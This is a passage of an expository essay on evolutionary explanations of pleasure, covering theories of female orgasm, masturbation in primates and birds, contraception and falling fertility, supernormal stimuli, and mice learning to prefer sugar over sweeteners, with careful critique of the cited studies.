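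In 1993 the biologists Robin Baker and Mark Bellis had couples collect the semen that flowed back out after sex, and reported that women retained more sperm if they had an orgasm between one minute before ejaculation and 45 minutes after it. Lloyd objected that the samples were small and far from normally distributed, that the size of the subsamples changed without justification, and that the statistical tests may have been inappropriate. Puts and Dawood reply that some couples probably gave incomplete responses, and that Baker and Bellis had justified their statistics in an earlier paper. They concede that when the women had orgasms, the men may have stayed inside longer or the women may have lain on their backs longer. Either difference could explain the higher retention even if the contractions of orgasm moved no sperm.

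Hrdy asks why selection would build something as elaborate as women's orgasm to transport sperm, and *An evolutionary behaviorist perspective on orgasm* endorses this objection. Basanta and Nuño de la Rosa conclude that, on current evidence, orgasm plays no part in sperm transport.

If orgasm made conception much more likely, women who had more orgasms might have more children. Zietsch and Santtila (2013), in *No direct relationship between human female orgasm rate and number of offspring*, looked for this pattern in over 8,000 female twins and siblings. They found a very weak correlation, which was not statistically significant after they controlled for relationship length and frequency of intercourse. They also found no sign that the same genes influenced both orgasm rate and number of children.

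This is good evidence against a large direct effect on fertility today, but weaker evidence about the past, because contraception can hide an effect that mattered to our ancestors. If orgasm raised fertility by making women want sex more often, adjusting for frequency of intercourse would also hide that effect.

### Does it bind partners or choose between them?

The pleasure of orgasm could have been useful even if the contractions were not. Puts and Dawood observe that ejaculation delivers sperm whether or not it feels good, and that the pleasure has the separate function of making men want to mate again. They think Lloyd neglects the same possibility in women because she focuses on pelvic physiology. In a survey of 202 women, 76 per cent said that orgasm with a partner was at least somewhat important to them.

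One version of this idea is that orgasm binds a woman to a man who will help raise her children. Women who have orgasms more often during intercourse report more satisfaction, intimacy and love in their relationships, and oxytocin helps form bonds between mates in other mammals. But other findings that Puts and colleagues review count against this version. In one large survey, orgasm was least frequent among married and cohabiting women and most frequent among women who had been dating their partner for less than three months. In another study, relationship satisfaction no longer predicted orgasm after the researchers controlled for how attractive the women found their partners.

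*Female Orgasm Rates are Largely Independent of Other Traits* (Zietsch, Miller and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea using questionnaires from 2,914 Australian female twins. If orgasm strengthens bonds, women who have it often should tend to be in committed relationships. If it rewards intercourse and so increases desire, they should have a stronger libido. The researchers compared orgasm rates during intercourse, other sex and masturbation with 19 traits, including marital status, libido and interest in uncommitted sex. Every correlation was weak or absent, and none had a significant genetic component.

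The byproduct hypothesis predicted this result, since a trait that is not under selection should vary widely and correlate little with traits that affect fitness. The study was less suited to testing whether orgasm helps women choose between men, because it used each woman's reported usual rate of orgasm and did not compare her partners.

Puts and colleagues favour this last theory, in a version they call sire choice. They propose that women have orgasms more readily with men whose genes would benefit their children, and that the orgasm makes conception by those men more likely. This would explain why women don't reliably have orgasms during intercourse. In a 1995 study of 86 couples, Thornhill and colleagues found that women had more orgasms during intercourse if their partners had more symmetrical bodies. Biologists use symmetry as a rough sign of good genes, because mutations and infections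 can disturb growth. The partner's symmetry did not predict orgasm from oral sex or masturbation.

Thornhill's team also expected men's symmetry to matter most for orgasms whose timing, according to Baker and Bellis, helps women retain sperm. Symmetry was a statistically significant predictor of these orgasms but not of others. However, Lloyd noted that the difference between the two effects was not itself significant. This undermines the claim about timing, but not the overall link between symmetry and orgasm.

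Puts, Welling and colleagues (2011), in *Men's masculinity and attractiveness predict their female partners' reported orgasm frequency*, studied 110 couples from an American university. They combined facial measurements, ratings by strangers and ratings by partners into scores for each man's masculinity and attractiveness. For each standard deviation increase in a man's masculinity score, his partner scored on average 0.36 standard deviations higher on a measure of how often and how early she had orgasms during intercourse. More attractive men had partners who more often had orgasms during or after the man's ejaculation. Neither score predicted the women's orgasms from masturbation or other kinds of sex.

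These results are fragile. The reported degrees of freedom imply that only about 40 couples had complete data for the main analyses, and the link with masculinity barely reached significance (*p* = 0.039). The partners of men who considered themselves dominant had fewer orgasms, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that treats dominance as a sign of good genes.

Comparisons between women are also hard to interpret because fit, healthy women might both have orgasms more easily and attract more desirable men. Sherlock and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each woman to compare two former partners, the one with whom she had orgasms most easily and the one with whom she had the most difficulty. The 71 women who gave usable answers rated the first man as more attractive, funny, creative, warm and faithful, and as better smelling. After correction for the number of comparisons, the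 two men did not differ reliably in height, muscularity, dominance or depth of voice, although several of these are supposed signs of good genes.

The men also behaved differently during sex. Foreplay lasted about 18 minutes on average with the first partner and 10 with the second, and the first gave more oral sex and clitoral stimulation. The women may have remembered a man more kindly because the sex was good. Even if their ratings were accurate, an attentive lover would cause more orgasms whether or not women's orgasm had evolved for choosing mates.

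Puts and colleagues had earlier tallied how many of each hypothesis's predictions the evidence met. They counted all seven for sire choice, two of five for pair bonding and one of seven for the byproduct hypothesis. However, one of the seven for sire choice, that orgasm promotes conception, depends on the disputed evidence about sperm. Women do seem to respond differently to different men, but the evidence that this response improved their children's genes is much weaker.

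### Testing the byproduct hypothesis on brothers and sisters

In *Genetic analysis of orgasmic function in twins and siblings*, Zietsch and Santtila (2011) looked for a genetic link between the sexes that the byproduct hypothesis seems to require. They reasoned that if selection on men maintains women's orgasm, some of the same genes should influence how readily both sexes have orgasms. Men who orgasm easily should then tend to have sisters who do too.

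Zietsch and Santtila used questionnaires from more than 10,000 Finnish twins and siblings. These included 2,287 pairs of same-sex twins and 1,803 pairs of opposite-sex twins, according to The Dish's *The Origins Of The Orgasm* (2011). Non-identical twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, whether or not they are of the same sex. According to Popular Science's *What Is the Point of the Female Orgasm?*, identical twins resembled each other strongly in orgasmic function, and same-sex non-identical twins and siblings did so more weakly but still significantly. Opposite-sex pairs showed no significant resemblance. Zietsch and Santtila concluded that different genes cause the variation in men and in women, so selection on men's orgasm cannot have much effect on women's.

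One difficulty is that women and men answered different questions. Women reported how often they reached orgasm and how hard it was, while men reported how quickly they ejaculated and how often they did so too soon or too late. A man who ejaculates within a minute is not obviously the counterpart of a woman who has orgasms easily, so a real genetic link between male and female orgasm might not show up in these answers.

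Puts and colleagues reject the byproduct hypothesis, but they point out that strong selection on men may long ago have made the genes for the basic capacity for orgasm universal. Those genes could not then explain why some people have orgasms more easily than others, just as the genes that give everyone two legs do not explain why some people run faster. Studies of such differences would therefore not detect them. Selection could still preserve the capacity in both sexes by removing rare mutations that destroy it in men.

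The Finnish study therefore counts against the idea that selection on how quickly or easily men climax also affects women's orgasm. It leaves open whether selection on men gave women the capacity for orgasm in the first place, as Symons and Gould proposed.

Variation in genital size is weak evidence for the byproduct hypothesis. In 2008 the psychologist Kim Wallen and Lloyd reported that clitoral length varies more, relative to its average, than penile length. They inferred that selection has acted less strongly on women's orgasm. Vincent Lynch disputed the finding in *Clitoral and penile size variability are not significantly different* (2008). He and the biologist David Hosken also challenged the inference, because strong selection does not always reduce variation.

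The comparison has other weaknesses. Selection also acts on the penis for its role in insemination and urination, and Masters and Johnson's research in the 1960s found that the size of the clitoris does not affect the ability to have orgasms. Measurement error could also produce the difference. The clitorises in the data were on average 16 per cent as long as the penises, so a two-millimetre error would be proportionally about six times as large for a clitoris as for a penis.

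### A reflex that once released eggs

The biologists Mihaela Pavlicev and Günter Wagner think both sides have focused too much on humans. In *The evolutionary origin of female orgasm* (2016), they ask what the trait was in our distant ancestors. In rabbits, cats, ferrets and camels, mating sets off a surge of hormones that makes the ovaries release eggs. A similar surge accompanies women's orgasm, and Pavlicev and Wagner propose that the orgasm descends from this reflex.

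They argue that ovulation triggered by mating is the older system in mammals. According to Yale Daily News, they reason that it allowed females to make the most of rare encounters with males, and that regular ovulation evolved once group living made males easier to find. The reflex was then no longer needed to trigger ovulation. In animals that still need it, the clitoris lies inside or close to the canal used in mating, so mating can stimulate it directly. In our lineage the clitoris moved further away, which would explain why intercourse alone often doesn't produce an orgasm.

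*An experimental test of the ovulatory homolog model of female orgasm* (Pavlicev, Zupan and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea with fluoxetine (Prozac), an antidepressant that often delays or prevents orgasm in people. If orgasm shares a mechanism with the reflex that makes rabbits ovulate when they mate, the drug should also interfere with ovulation. Female rabbits given fluoxetine daily for two weeks released about 30 per cent fewer eggs after mating than untreated rabbits. In a second experiment, the researchers triggered ovulation with a hormone that acts on the ovaries without going through the brain, and the treated rabbits ovulated only 8 per cent less, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the drug had interfered with the reflex in the brain and not with the ovaries.

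The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *A Frank Look at Female Orgasms and Rabbits*, calls the evidence extremely thin. The first experiment compared 12 rabbits given one of two doses of fluoxetine with 9 untreated rabbits. Neither dose had a significant effect by itself. Oddly, the lower dose had the larger effect, and at the end of the two weeks the researchers found no fluoxetine in the rabbits' blood. According to project notes on the website Experiment, rabbits may clear the drug much faster than people do, and the treated animals had extra degenerated follicles, a possible sign that the drug had poisoned the ovaries.

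The second experiment was meant to rule out an effect on the ovaries, but the two drops may not differ just because one small experiment found a significant drop and another found a non-significant one. The evolutionary biologist Marlene Zuk told PBS in *Rabbit study hints at the origins of the female orgasm* that some other effect of fluoxetine might explain the result. The experiment is consistent with the theory but only modestly supports a claim about events in early mammals.

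If Pavlicev and Wagner are right, selection favoured the orgasm reflex in females because it triggered ovulation. Women's orgasm would then be an adaptation that has lost its original use, like the shrunken eyes of a cave fish, and not a spandrel in the strict sense. Lloyd, describing this account to NPR (2016), called it "a byproduct of ancient ovulation", but that is a loose use of "byproduct", because on this account selection once favoured the trait for its own effects.

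The theory also has to explain why the reflex has lasted so long without a function. Wagner told Technology Networks (*Researchers Discover a Possible Origin of the Female Orgasm*) that he and his colleagues had only speculative ideas about this. Lloyd suggested to PBS that both accounts might be true. Ovulation might explain where orgasm came from, and development shared with men might explain why women still have it. In that case, selection on men would maintain a reflex in women that first evolved through selection on females.

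The pleasure might have a different history from the reflex. Nobody knows whether a rabbit enjoys the stimulation that makes it ovulate. If the ancestral reflex worked without pleasure, the pleasure may have come later and could still be a byproduct, even though the reflex was an adaptation in females.

### What a byproduct origin would prove

If Symons, Gould and Lloyd are right, an intense pleasure can exist in one sex even though selection favoured it only in the other. We could not then assume that a strong pleasure helped the ancestors who felt it. The evidence does not yet establish the byproduct hypothesis, which Basanta and Nuño de la Rosa still describe as controversial. But it remains a serious possibility, and the case for each adaptive explanation has large gaps.

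Even if women's orgasm originated as a byproduct of selection on men, that would not show that seeking orgasm lowers a woman's fitness. Zietsch and Santtila found almost no relation between women's orgasm rate and their number of children.

Whether masturbating reduces a woman's expected number of descendants depends on what she would otherwise have done. It makes no difference on a day when she could not have conceived, but it may reduce the number if it replaces sex that might have given her a child. This holds whether her capacity for orgasm came from selection on men, from its role in choosing mates, or from an older mechanism for releasing eggs.

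## Does sex for pleasure work against reproduction, and is selection responding?

The anthropologist Agustín Fuentes points out in *Sex Doesn't Have to Make Sense* that most human sex, including intercourse between men and women, does not lead to reproduction, and that much of it happens when conception is impossible. Much of the sex that cannot lead to conception does not reduce the number of descendants people have. A couple who have sex during a pregnancy, for instance, give up no chance of conceiving. Selection only had to make people want sex often enough for some of it to produce children. A desire that arose only on fertile days would save effort, but people would need a reliable way to recognise those days.

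Infertile sex may also raise fitness indirectly. Fuentes notes that in humans, other primates, whales and dolphins, sex can help individuals form bonds, settle conflicts and support one another. Bonobos have sex in both same-sex and mixed-sex pairs, often around food or after a quarrel. If a female bonobo keeps allies by having sex with other females, and those allies help her feed and protect her young, the sex may increase her number of descendants. Among humans, sex between pregnancies may help keep a couple together while their children are small. Fuentes does not measure these benefits, and some sexual acts probably have none. But a brief act that replaces no chance of conceiving lowers fitness so little that a very small benefit would make up for it.

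### Masturbation in other animals

Masturbation involves no partner, so it cannot help in this way. It takes time and energy and, in males, uses up sperm. Moncoucy and colleagues cite it as an example of getting a pleasure without its usual cause. In *The evolution of masturbation is associated with postcopulatory selection and pathogen avoidance*, Brindle, Ferguson-Gow and colleagues (2023) asked whether it might still have benefits. They gathered data on 105 primate species from 246 publications and 150 questionnaires and messages from primatologists and zookeepers. In their data, 73 per cent of the studies of wild males and 35 per cent of the studies of wild females recorded masturbation, so captivity cannot be the whole explanation. From the family tree of living species, they inferred that the common ancestor of monkeys and apes probably masturbated too.

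Researchers have tested two possible benefits of masturbation for males. The first is an advantage in sperm competition, which occurs when females mate with several males. A male who masturbates before mating may replace old sperm with fresh or be ready to ejaculate sooner. Ejaculating sooner may help low-ranking marine iguanas, which risk losing out to rivals. The second is protection from infection. Semen kills some bacteria, so masturbating after mating may flush infections out of the urethra.

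In males, the evidence fitted both ideas. Where females mated with only one male, lineages both gained and lost masturbation, but where females mated with several, lineages that had it almost never lost it. The pattern was similar for sexually transmitted infection. The researchers calculated that the data were about 280 times as probable if masturbation and infection had evolved together than if they had evolved independently. For masturbation and mating system, the figure was only about 3.4. The researchers found neither link in females.

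The mating-system result is also weak because species with large testes for their body size, another sign of sperm competition, were no more likely to masturbate. The stronger result for infection may partly reflect how closely people have watched each species. A single sighting was enough to classify a species as masturbating, even if ten other observers had never seen it. The best-studied species are therefore the most likely to have both masturbation and an infection on record.

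Comparing species also cannot show when animals masturbate, which matters because masturbation would have to follow mating to clean the genitals afterwards. Waterman (2010), in *The Adaptive Function of Masturbation in a Promiscuous African Ground Squirrel*, recorded the timing in wild Cape ground squirrels in Namibia. Males masturbated far more on days when a female was in oestrus, and mostly after copulating. Dominant males copulated more and also masturbated more, so masturbation was not a substitute for mating. Waterman suggests that it may be a form of genital grooming.

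The evidence from birds is less clear. Heys, Arbuckle and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Masturbation in Birds*, combined published reports with surveys of experts and bird keepers, covering 120 species. They found masturbation in both sexes, more often in males, and more commonly in wild birds than in captive ones. It was also more likely in species that mate indiscriminately than in species that form lasting pairs. They conclude that masturbation might improve reproductive success, provide an outlet for strong sexual arousal, or both. If it is only an outlet, it is a byproduct of arousal that selection favoured for other reasons.

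These studies make masturbation a poor example of pleasure working against reproduction. It may raise fitness in some males, and where it has no benefit it may lower fitness very little, unless it replaces matings the animal could have had. It still illustrates how an animal's aim can differ from the reproductive benefit of what it does. A squirrel presumably knows nothing about infection, and Brindle and colleagues say that the same pleasure reinforces genital stimulation with or without a partner.

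### Status, sex and children

Contraception is a stronger case than masturbation, because it takes effect when sex would otherwise produce a child. It might also explain why powerful men in rich modern countries no longer seemed to father more children than other men. High-ranking males father more young in most social species, and powerful men did too in many past societies. The apparent loss of this link led some critics to doubt that evolution could explain modern behaviour at all.

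Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, argued that selection had given men a desire for copulation, and that high-status men were still getting more of it. To test this, he surveyed 433 French-speaking men in Quebec and estimated how many conceptions each would have caused without contraception. Let *p* be the chance that one act of intercourse leads to conception, *n* the number of partners a man had in a given period, and *k*ᵢ the number of times he had sex with partner *i*. Then:

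potential conceptions = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*ᵢ], summed over partners 1 to *n*

Each term is the probability that one particular partner conceives. If *p* is 0.03, the expected number of conceptions is 0.95 for a man who has sex 100 times with one partner and 2.63 for a man who has sex 10 times with each of ten partners. An extra partner adds more than extra sex with the same partner, because she cannot conceive again while she is pregnant.

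After controlling for age, Pérusse found no correlation between men's status and the number of children they had. Status did correlate with potential conceptions, at 0.16, and at 0.63 among unmarried men in their thirties. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would still have more children without contraception and monogamy.

Pérusse's study is suggestive but weak. Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, notes that the men were acquaintances of students at two universities and that some analyses included as few as 8 or 14 of them. Pérusse's summary attributes as much as 62 per cent of the variation in potential fertility to status, but that figure can apply only to a subgroup, since a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3 per cent. The formula also assumes that people would have had the same sexual encounters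 without contraception, but many women would probably have refused a casual partner if they had expected to become pregnant.

Kanazawa repeated the test with a representative American survey from 1988 to 1996. Among 3,181 men, those with higher incomes had had more partners and had sex more often, after adjustment for age, race, religion and marital status. Income and these other factors together explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in the number of partners. In a larger sample from the same survey, richer men had very slightly fewer children. Kanazawa attributes this to men's brains having difficulty comprehending modern contraception. This cannot be literally true of a man who buys condoms to avoid becoming a father, since he understands contraception and still wants sex just as much.

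Later research casts doubt on the puzzle itself. Fieder and Huber, in *The effects of sex and childlessness*, used official records for 7,000 Swedish men and 7,000 Swedish women born between 1945 and 1955, nearly all of whom had finished having children. Richer men had more children than poorer men, and the reason was that fewer of them had none. Among men who had at least one child, income made no significant difference. Their sample sizes imply the following rates of childlessness:

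| Income group | Childless men | Childless women |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 33% | 13% |
| Second | 22% | 11% |
| Third | 19% | 12% |
| Highest | 13% | 15% |

Fieder and Huber suggest that poorer men are more likely to remain single because women prefer partners with resources. Fatherhood might also have raised some men's incomes, since the records gave each man's income in 2000, after most of the children had been born. But other studies have found the same pattern. *Trends in Childlessness Among Highly Educated Men in Sweden* (Chudnovskaya, 2019) found that among graduates too, men with higher incomes were more likely to be fathers. *Salaries, degrees, and babies* found that Japanese men born in the early 1970s were more likely to have children the more they earned.

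In at least some places, men's status is still linked to how many children they have, despite contraception. In the Swedish data, higher status seems to help men find a partner to have a first child with, but to add hardly any children after that.

### Why do people have fewer children?

The United Nations puts world fertility at about 2.2 births per woman for 2025, only slightly above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable, and more than half of all countries are already below that level. The ability to have sex without conceiving does not by itself explain the fall in births, because most couples who use contraception also have children at some point. If a couple want two children and then stop, their enjoyment of sex explains why they keep having it and the pill explains why they don't have a third child, but neither explains why they wanted two children rather than six.

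*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews several of the many reasons researchers have proposed for why people now have fewer children. One is that far fewer children die. Having fewer children for this reason need not conflict with fitness, because parents who have three children and raise them all leave as many descendants as parents who have six and lose three. But lower child mortality cannot explain why so many people now have one child or none.

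Another reason is that children cost more now that most women can earn a wage, especially in the income women lose while caring for them. The Japanese study supports this, since women in regular employment were the least likely to have children. If sex without conception were the main cause of low fertility, it would not be obvious why births fell most among women with steady jobs and men with low incomes. Status may matter too, since people who put off having children to advance their careers are pursuing status, which once helped their ancestors raise larger families.

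Parents may also have fewer children in order to provide better for each one. If better-provided children went on to have more children themselves, a small family could leave as many descendants as a large one, or more. Counting grandchildren tests this. Collins and Page cite a study of men in New Mexico in which the number of grandchildren rose almost in proportion to the number of children, and a Swedish study in which the genetic influences on the two numbers were identical. Smaller families may well be richer and better educated, but in these populations they did not make up the difference in grandchildren. For many couples, then, stopping at two is probably a conflict in effect.

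The timing also suggests that new contraceptives alone did not cause the fall in fertility. Collins and Page describe research on Danish twins in which the fall occurred among people born between 1870 and 1910. Nearly all of them had finished having children before the pill existed. They must have used older methods, abstained or married later, and they would have had little reason to do so unless they wanted smaller families. Modern contraception made it easier to limit family size and removed most of the loss of pleasure involved.

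### Do people want children as well as sex?

Reliable contraception has not reduced births almost to zero, as it would have if sexual desire were the only thing that led people to reproduce. Many people must therefore want children, or at least be willing to have them. In national surveys in 1995, Canadian and American women both wanted 2.2 children on average. Yet in 2000 the fertility rate was 2.06 in the United States and only 1.49 in Canada, so something other than the number of children women wanted accounted for the difference.

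These surveys do not show why people want a baby. They may want one for its own sake, or because their parents and friends expect it. Genes seem to play some part. Collins and Page report an American study in which genetic differences accounted for between 24 and 76 per cent of the variation in how many children people desired, considered ideal or expected to have. Such estimates concern differences between people, so they do not explain why nearly everyone might share a fondness for babies.

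We might expect selection to have favoured love for existing children more strongly than a wish to conceive them. Before contraception, people who wanted sex usually had babies whether or not they wished for them, so the wish itself would have added few births. A baby's survival, however, depended on someone caring for it. If so, reproduction among people who use contraception now depends on a wish for children that mattered much less in the past.

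Even a strong wish for children differs from a wish for fitness. Someone who wants to be a parent may be fully content with one child, or with an adopted one, whereas someone aiming to maximise their descendants would want many biological children.

### Did selection hide ovulation from women?

People could control their fertility to some extent long before modern contraception by avoiding sex on certain days. In 1979 the biologist Nancy Burley proposed that selection had responded by making ovulation hard for women to detect. Female baboons have conspicuous swellings around ovulation, but women today rely on charts, test strips or wearable devices to find out when they are fertile. Burley suggested that ancestral women who could sense ovulation used this to avoid pregnancy, because childbirth was painful and dangerous. On her account, women who could not sense it conceived more often and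 passed this inability on to their daughters, so it spread.

If Burley is right, women knowingly acted against reproduction long before the pill, and selection reduced this conflict without changing what they wanted. They still wished to avoid some pregnancies but no longer knew how, because they could no longer sense ovulation. Selection could have worked this way even if the women who could sense ovulation had normal sexual desire on every other day. *Self-Deception about Fecundity in Women*, which models the hypothesis, similarly supposes that women may try to limit the burdens of pregnancy by having less interest in sex when they believe they are most fertile.

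The hypothesis is true only if our ancestors understood that sex causes pregnancy, and if the women who sensed ovulation avoided more pregnancies than was good for their fitness. The second condition is not obviously true, because a woman who waited until her youngest child was weaned might have raised more surviving children than one who conceived as soon as she could. Concealed ovulation has also evolved in some other primates, which presumably do not plan their families, so at least in those species it must have another explanation.

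The usual explanation for concealed ovulation has been that a man who cannot tell when his partner is fertile has to stay with her, and so helps to raise her children. ASU News' *Competition among human females likely contributed to concealed ovulation* (2021) describes a computer simulation that supports the idea that women evolved instead to conceal ovulation from one another. Either idea would account for the absence of visible signs. The main attraction of Burley's account is that it explains more directly why a woman should be unaware of her own ovulation, unless she would otherwise give it away by her behaviour, in which case the other two ideas could explain this as well. Burley's account is still a conjecture about motives for which no evidence survives.

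### Heritable fertility

Selection may be acting on fertility again. Before contraception, people who wanted sex and people who wanted children both had children, so selection could hardly favour one motive over the other. Now it can, because the two motives lead to different behaviour.

The evidence from twins fits this. In the Danish study, before fertility began to fall, genes had almost no influence on how many children women had. During the fall, genetic differences accounted for up to 40 to 50 per cent of the variation. Collins and Page explain that selection had already removed most of the genetic differences that affected family size, but that under the new conditions, differences that previously had no effect on it began to matter. They estimate that genes usually account for 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in modern populations.

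Suppose that of 100 couples, 50 have one child and 50 have three. The average is two children per couple, but the larger families produce 150 of the 200 children, so the average child comes from a family of (50 × 1 + 150 × 3) / 200 = 2.5 children. If family size were wholly inherited, the next generation would average 2.5 children per couple. If its heritability were 0.3, the average would rise by only 0.3 of that difference, from 2 to 2.15.

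Collins and Page added this effect to the United Nations' projections. They assumed enough random variation in family size that the average child comes from a family with one more child than the average woman has. With a heritability of 0.3 and six five-year steps in a generation, fertility then rises by 0.3 / 6 = 0.05 children per woman every five years in countries where it has finished declining, or 0.85 over 85 years. Including the effect raised the median projection of fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 for the world and from 1.83 to 2.46 for Europe. It raised the projected world population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion.

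World fertility has already fallen to roughly the level that Collins and Page projected for the 2090s. Selection may still be pushing births up while other changes push them down faster, so this does not refute the mechanism. Collins and Page acknowledge that they assumed no new shocks or ways of life that would reduce fertility further. They also discuss a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues in which people copy a low-fertility way of life from others. Those who prefer large families despite its appeal gradually become more numerous there, and births recover. But if new low-fertility ways of life keep appearing, fertility can stay low.

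A tendency to take after one's parents also doesn't guarantee that a population will grow. Suppose couples in one community average three children, while couples around them average one. Three children is 1.5 times the number needed to replace two parents. If 80 per cent of the children keep to the community's ways, its next generation will be 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as large. If only 60 per cent do, it will be 0.9 times as large, so the community will shrink despite its large families and the majority of children who stay. Without converts, it must keep more than two-thirds of its children to grow. It must also continue to have large families, and in many countries the groups with the highest fertility are having fewer children than they used to.

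*Composition Beats Collapse*, by Galiani and Sosa, uses American and global data to calibrate a model in which parents pass on their culture. It finds that some groups have high fertility and also retain a high share of their children. In the simulations, these groups, many of them religious, become a growing part of the population until its total size increases again. This result depends on the groups keeping their children as members for many generations, which is difficult to predict from present behaviour. Selection here would also act more on traditions than on genes.

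If fertility does recover because of genetic selection, people will not necessarily want children more than before. Collins and Page list several inherited traits that could be responsible, including a preference for children, conscientiousness, the ability to attract a mate and physical fertility. If people who are careless with contraception have more children, carelessness could spread and raise fertility without changing what people want. Their aims would then differ from the ends of natural selection as much as before.

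### How far have humans diverged?

Pinker (1997), in *Against Nature*, thinks the divergence is plain. If people were trying to maximise their fitness, he writes, much of what they do would be a recipe for "genetic suicide". They use contraception, adopt unrelated children, take vows of celibacy and watch pornography when they could be looking for a mate. He considers it strained to explain each of these by a hidden fitness benefit, such as the suggestion that celibate people make up for having no children by helping to raise many nieces and nephews. In *How the Mind Works*, also published in 1997, Pinker added that he was childless by choice and did not mind failing to pass on his genes.

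Pinker warns against treating the spread of our genes as our deepest, hidden motive, and he does not mean that genes really have wishes to defy. A reviewer had argued that birds that mate outside their pair are not really committing adultery, because birds aim to make babies and adulterers try to avoid them. Pinker replies that the birds are not trying to make babies either, since they don't know that mating produces them. Both birds and adulterers want sex, but the adulterers know it can lead to babies and are able to prevent that.

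Others think this story is exaggerated. Katja Grace doubts that humans have abandoned fitness, and Kaj Sotala doubts that fitness was ever a target for them to abandon. Both were responding to an argument in which humans are a precedent for AI systems that come to pursue something other than what their training rewarded.

The first doubt has some merit, since there are more than eight billion people, most adults still become parents, and many would make great sacrifices for their children. But fitness is relative, and a species can be numerous even if many of its members have far fewer children than they could raise.

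Sotala rightly argues that selection favoured particular traits in particular environments, and that fitness measures how strongly it favoured them, so people who use contraception are not disobeying an instruction to reproduce. But their choice can still conflict with reproduction in its effects, because a couple who could have raised three children and choose to have none will leave fewer descendants, whether or not fitness was ever anyone's target.

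## Can the pursuit of pleasure cost an animal its food, health or life?

Some laboratory rats have starved because they spent their feeding time pressing a lever that stimulated their brains, and some people die of drugs that they first took for pleasure. Couples who use contraception may have fewer descendants, but they do not usually go hungry or fall ill for the sake of sex. The rats and the drug deaths look like the clearest cases of pleasure reducing fitness. But a case counts only if the behavior actually reduces fitness and pleasure drives it, and many famous examples clearly meet only one of these conditions.

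### Giant eggs and beer bottles

The zoologist Niko Tinbergen found that animals sometimes prefer an exaggerated dummy to the real thing. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. In Tinbergen's experiments, they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers, which are wading birds, tried to sit on a dummy egg far larger than their own. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli.

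Selection can easily leave a preference for giant dummy eggs in place, because birds never meet one in the wild and a short experiment does them little harm. A young cuckoo, however, does real damage. It throws the other eggs out of a reed warbler's nest, then begs with calls that sound like a whole brood. The warblers lose that brood and feed the cuckoo for weeks, so the effect of their behaviour conflicts with the ends of natural selection.

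People can set such traps by accident. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia that were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny like the females, with small bumps near the base that reflected light much as the pits on a female's wing cases do. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and two had attracted males within half an hour. The two entomologists saw a total of six males mount bottles. Ants attacked one male while he was trying to mate.

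Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when a rapid change in the environment leads animals to choose something harmful over a better available option because they rely on a cue that used to guide them well. Female mayflies, for example, find water by the polarised light it reflects. Asphalt also polarises light, so some lay their eggs on roads, where the eggs dry out.

The effects of the mayfly's behaviour clearly conflict with the ends of natural selection, and the same is probably true for any beetle that misses a mating, but neither animal needs to feel pleasure to behave this way. A mayfly that felt nothing would make the same mistake if it had inherited a tendency to lay eggs where light is strongly polarised. Both cases are mismatches rather than shortcuts, so they are no evidence that a feeling has become an end.

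### Sweetness without sugar

There is good reason to think that sweetness involves pleasure. Moncoucy and colleagues suggest that enjoying sugar encouraged our ancestors to look for quick energy when food was scarce. An artificial sweetener activates the same receptors on the tongue as sugar but provides almost no energy. An animal that cared only about the taste should like the sweetener as much as sugar.

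Mice can learn to prefer sugar to a calorie-free sweetener. *Learning of food preferences* describes an experiment from Tan and colleagues' *The gut–brain axis mediates sugar preference* (2020), in which mice had two bottles for 48 hours. One contained glucose at about the sugar concentration of cola, and the other contained the sweetener acesulfame K. The mice drank similar amounts from each at first, but strongly preferred the glucose by the end of the test.

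The difference arises after the drink leaves the mouth. Tan and colleagues put glucose directly into the intestine and found that it activated a group of nerve cells in the brainstem, while the sweetener did not. The response disappeared when they cut the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* adds that silencing these brainstem cells prevented mice from developing a preference for sugar but left their inborn attraction to sweet tastes intact. According to *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, mice that lack sweet receptors can still come to prefer sugar.

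Mice have therefore evolved a second check on sweetness. As in Dayan's model, taste provides an early guess about a food's value and the gut corrects it. Unlike the imaginary animal that always went to whatever was sweet, a mouse could learn to avoid sweet items that provide no nourishment.

The second check is also only a proxy. Tan and colleagues gave mice a modified form of glucose that the body cannot burn as fuel but that still activates the glucose sensor in the gut. The mice came to prefer it to the sweetener, although neither provided energy. Mice can still distinguish it from real glucose, however. *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* reports that mice much preferred flavours they had tasted while real glucose was infused into their stomachs to flavours they had tasted during infusions of the imitation. Real glucose also raised dopamine, a chemical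 messenger, in the brain's reward circuits when it entered the vein that carries blood from the gut to the liver, whereas the imitation did not. The body seems to check sugar at least three times, in the mouth, in the gut and after absorption.

Researchers have not settled exactly how the gut's signal travels, though it is much better established that the body checks food after swallowing. Several older studies cut the vagus nerve's branches below the diaphragm and found that animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* reports that the vagus nerve responds to both sugars and sweeteners, so the brain cannot distinguish them merely by whether the nerve responds. It also reports that silencing a particular type of gut sensor cell stopped mice from showing their learned preference for sugar over the sweetener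 sucralose. Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, found that glucose in the intestine activates the frontal cortex through the vagus nerve and dopamine.

An experimenter can override an animal's preference for food that provides energy by acting on its brain directly. *Nesfatin-1 decreases the motivational and rewarding value of food* describes eight mice whose dopamine neurons responded to light. When the mice could choose between sugar and sucralose, a sweetener that gave them no energy, they took 81.7 per cent of their drink from the sugar bottle. The next day, every third lick at the sucralose bottle triggered a pulse of laser light, and the sugar bottle's share dropped to 19.9 per cent.

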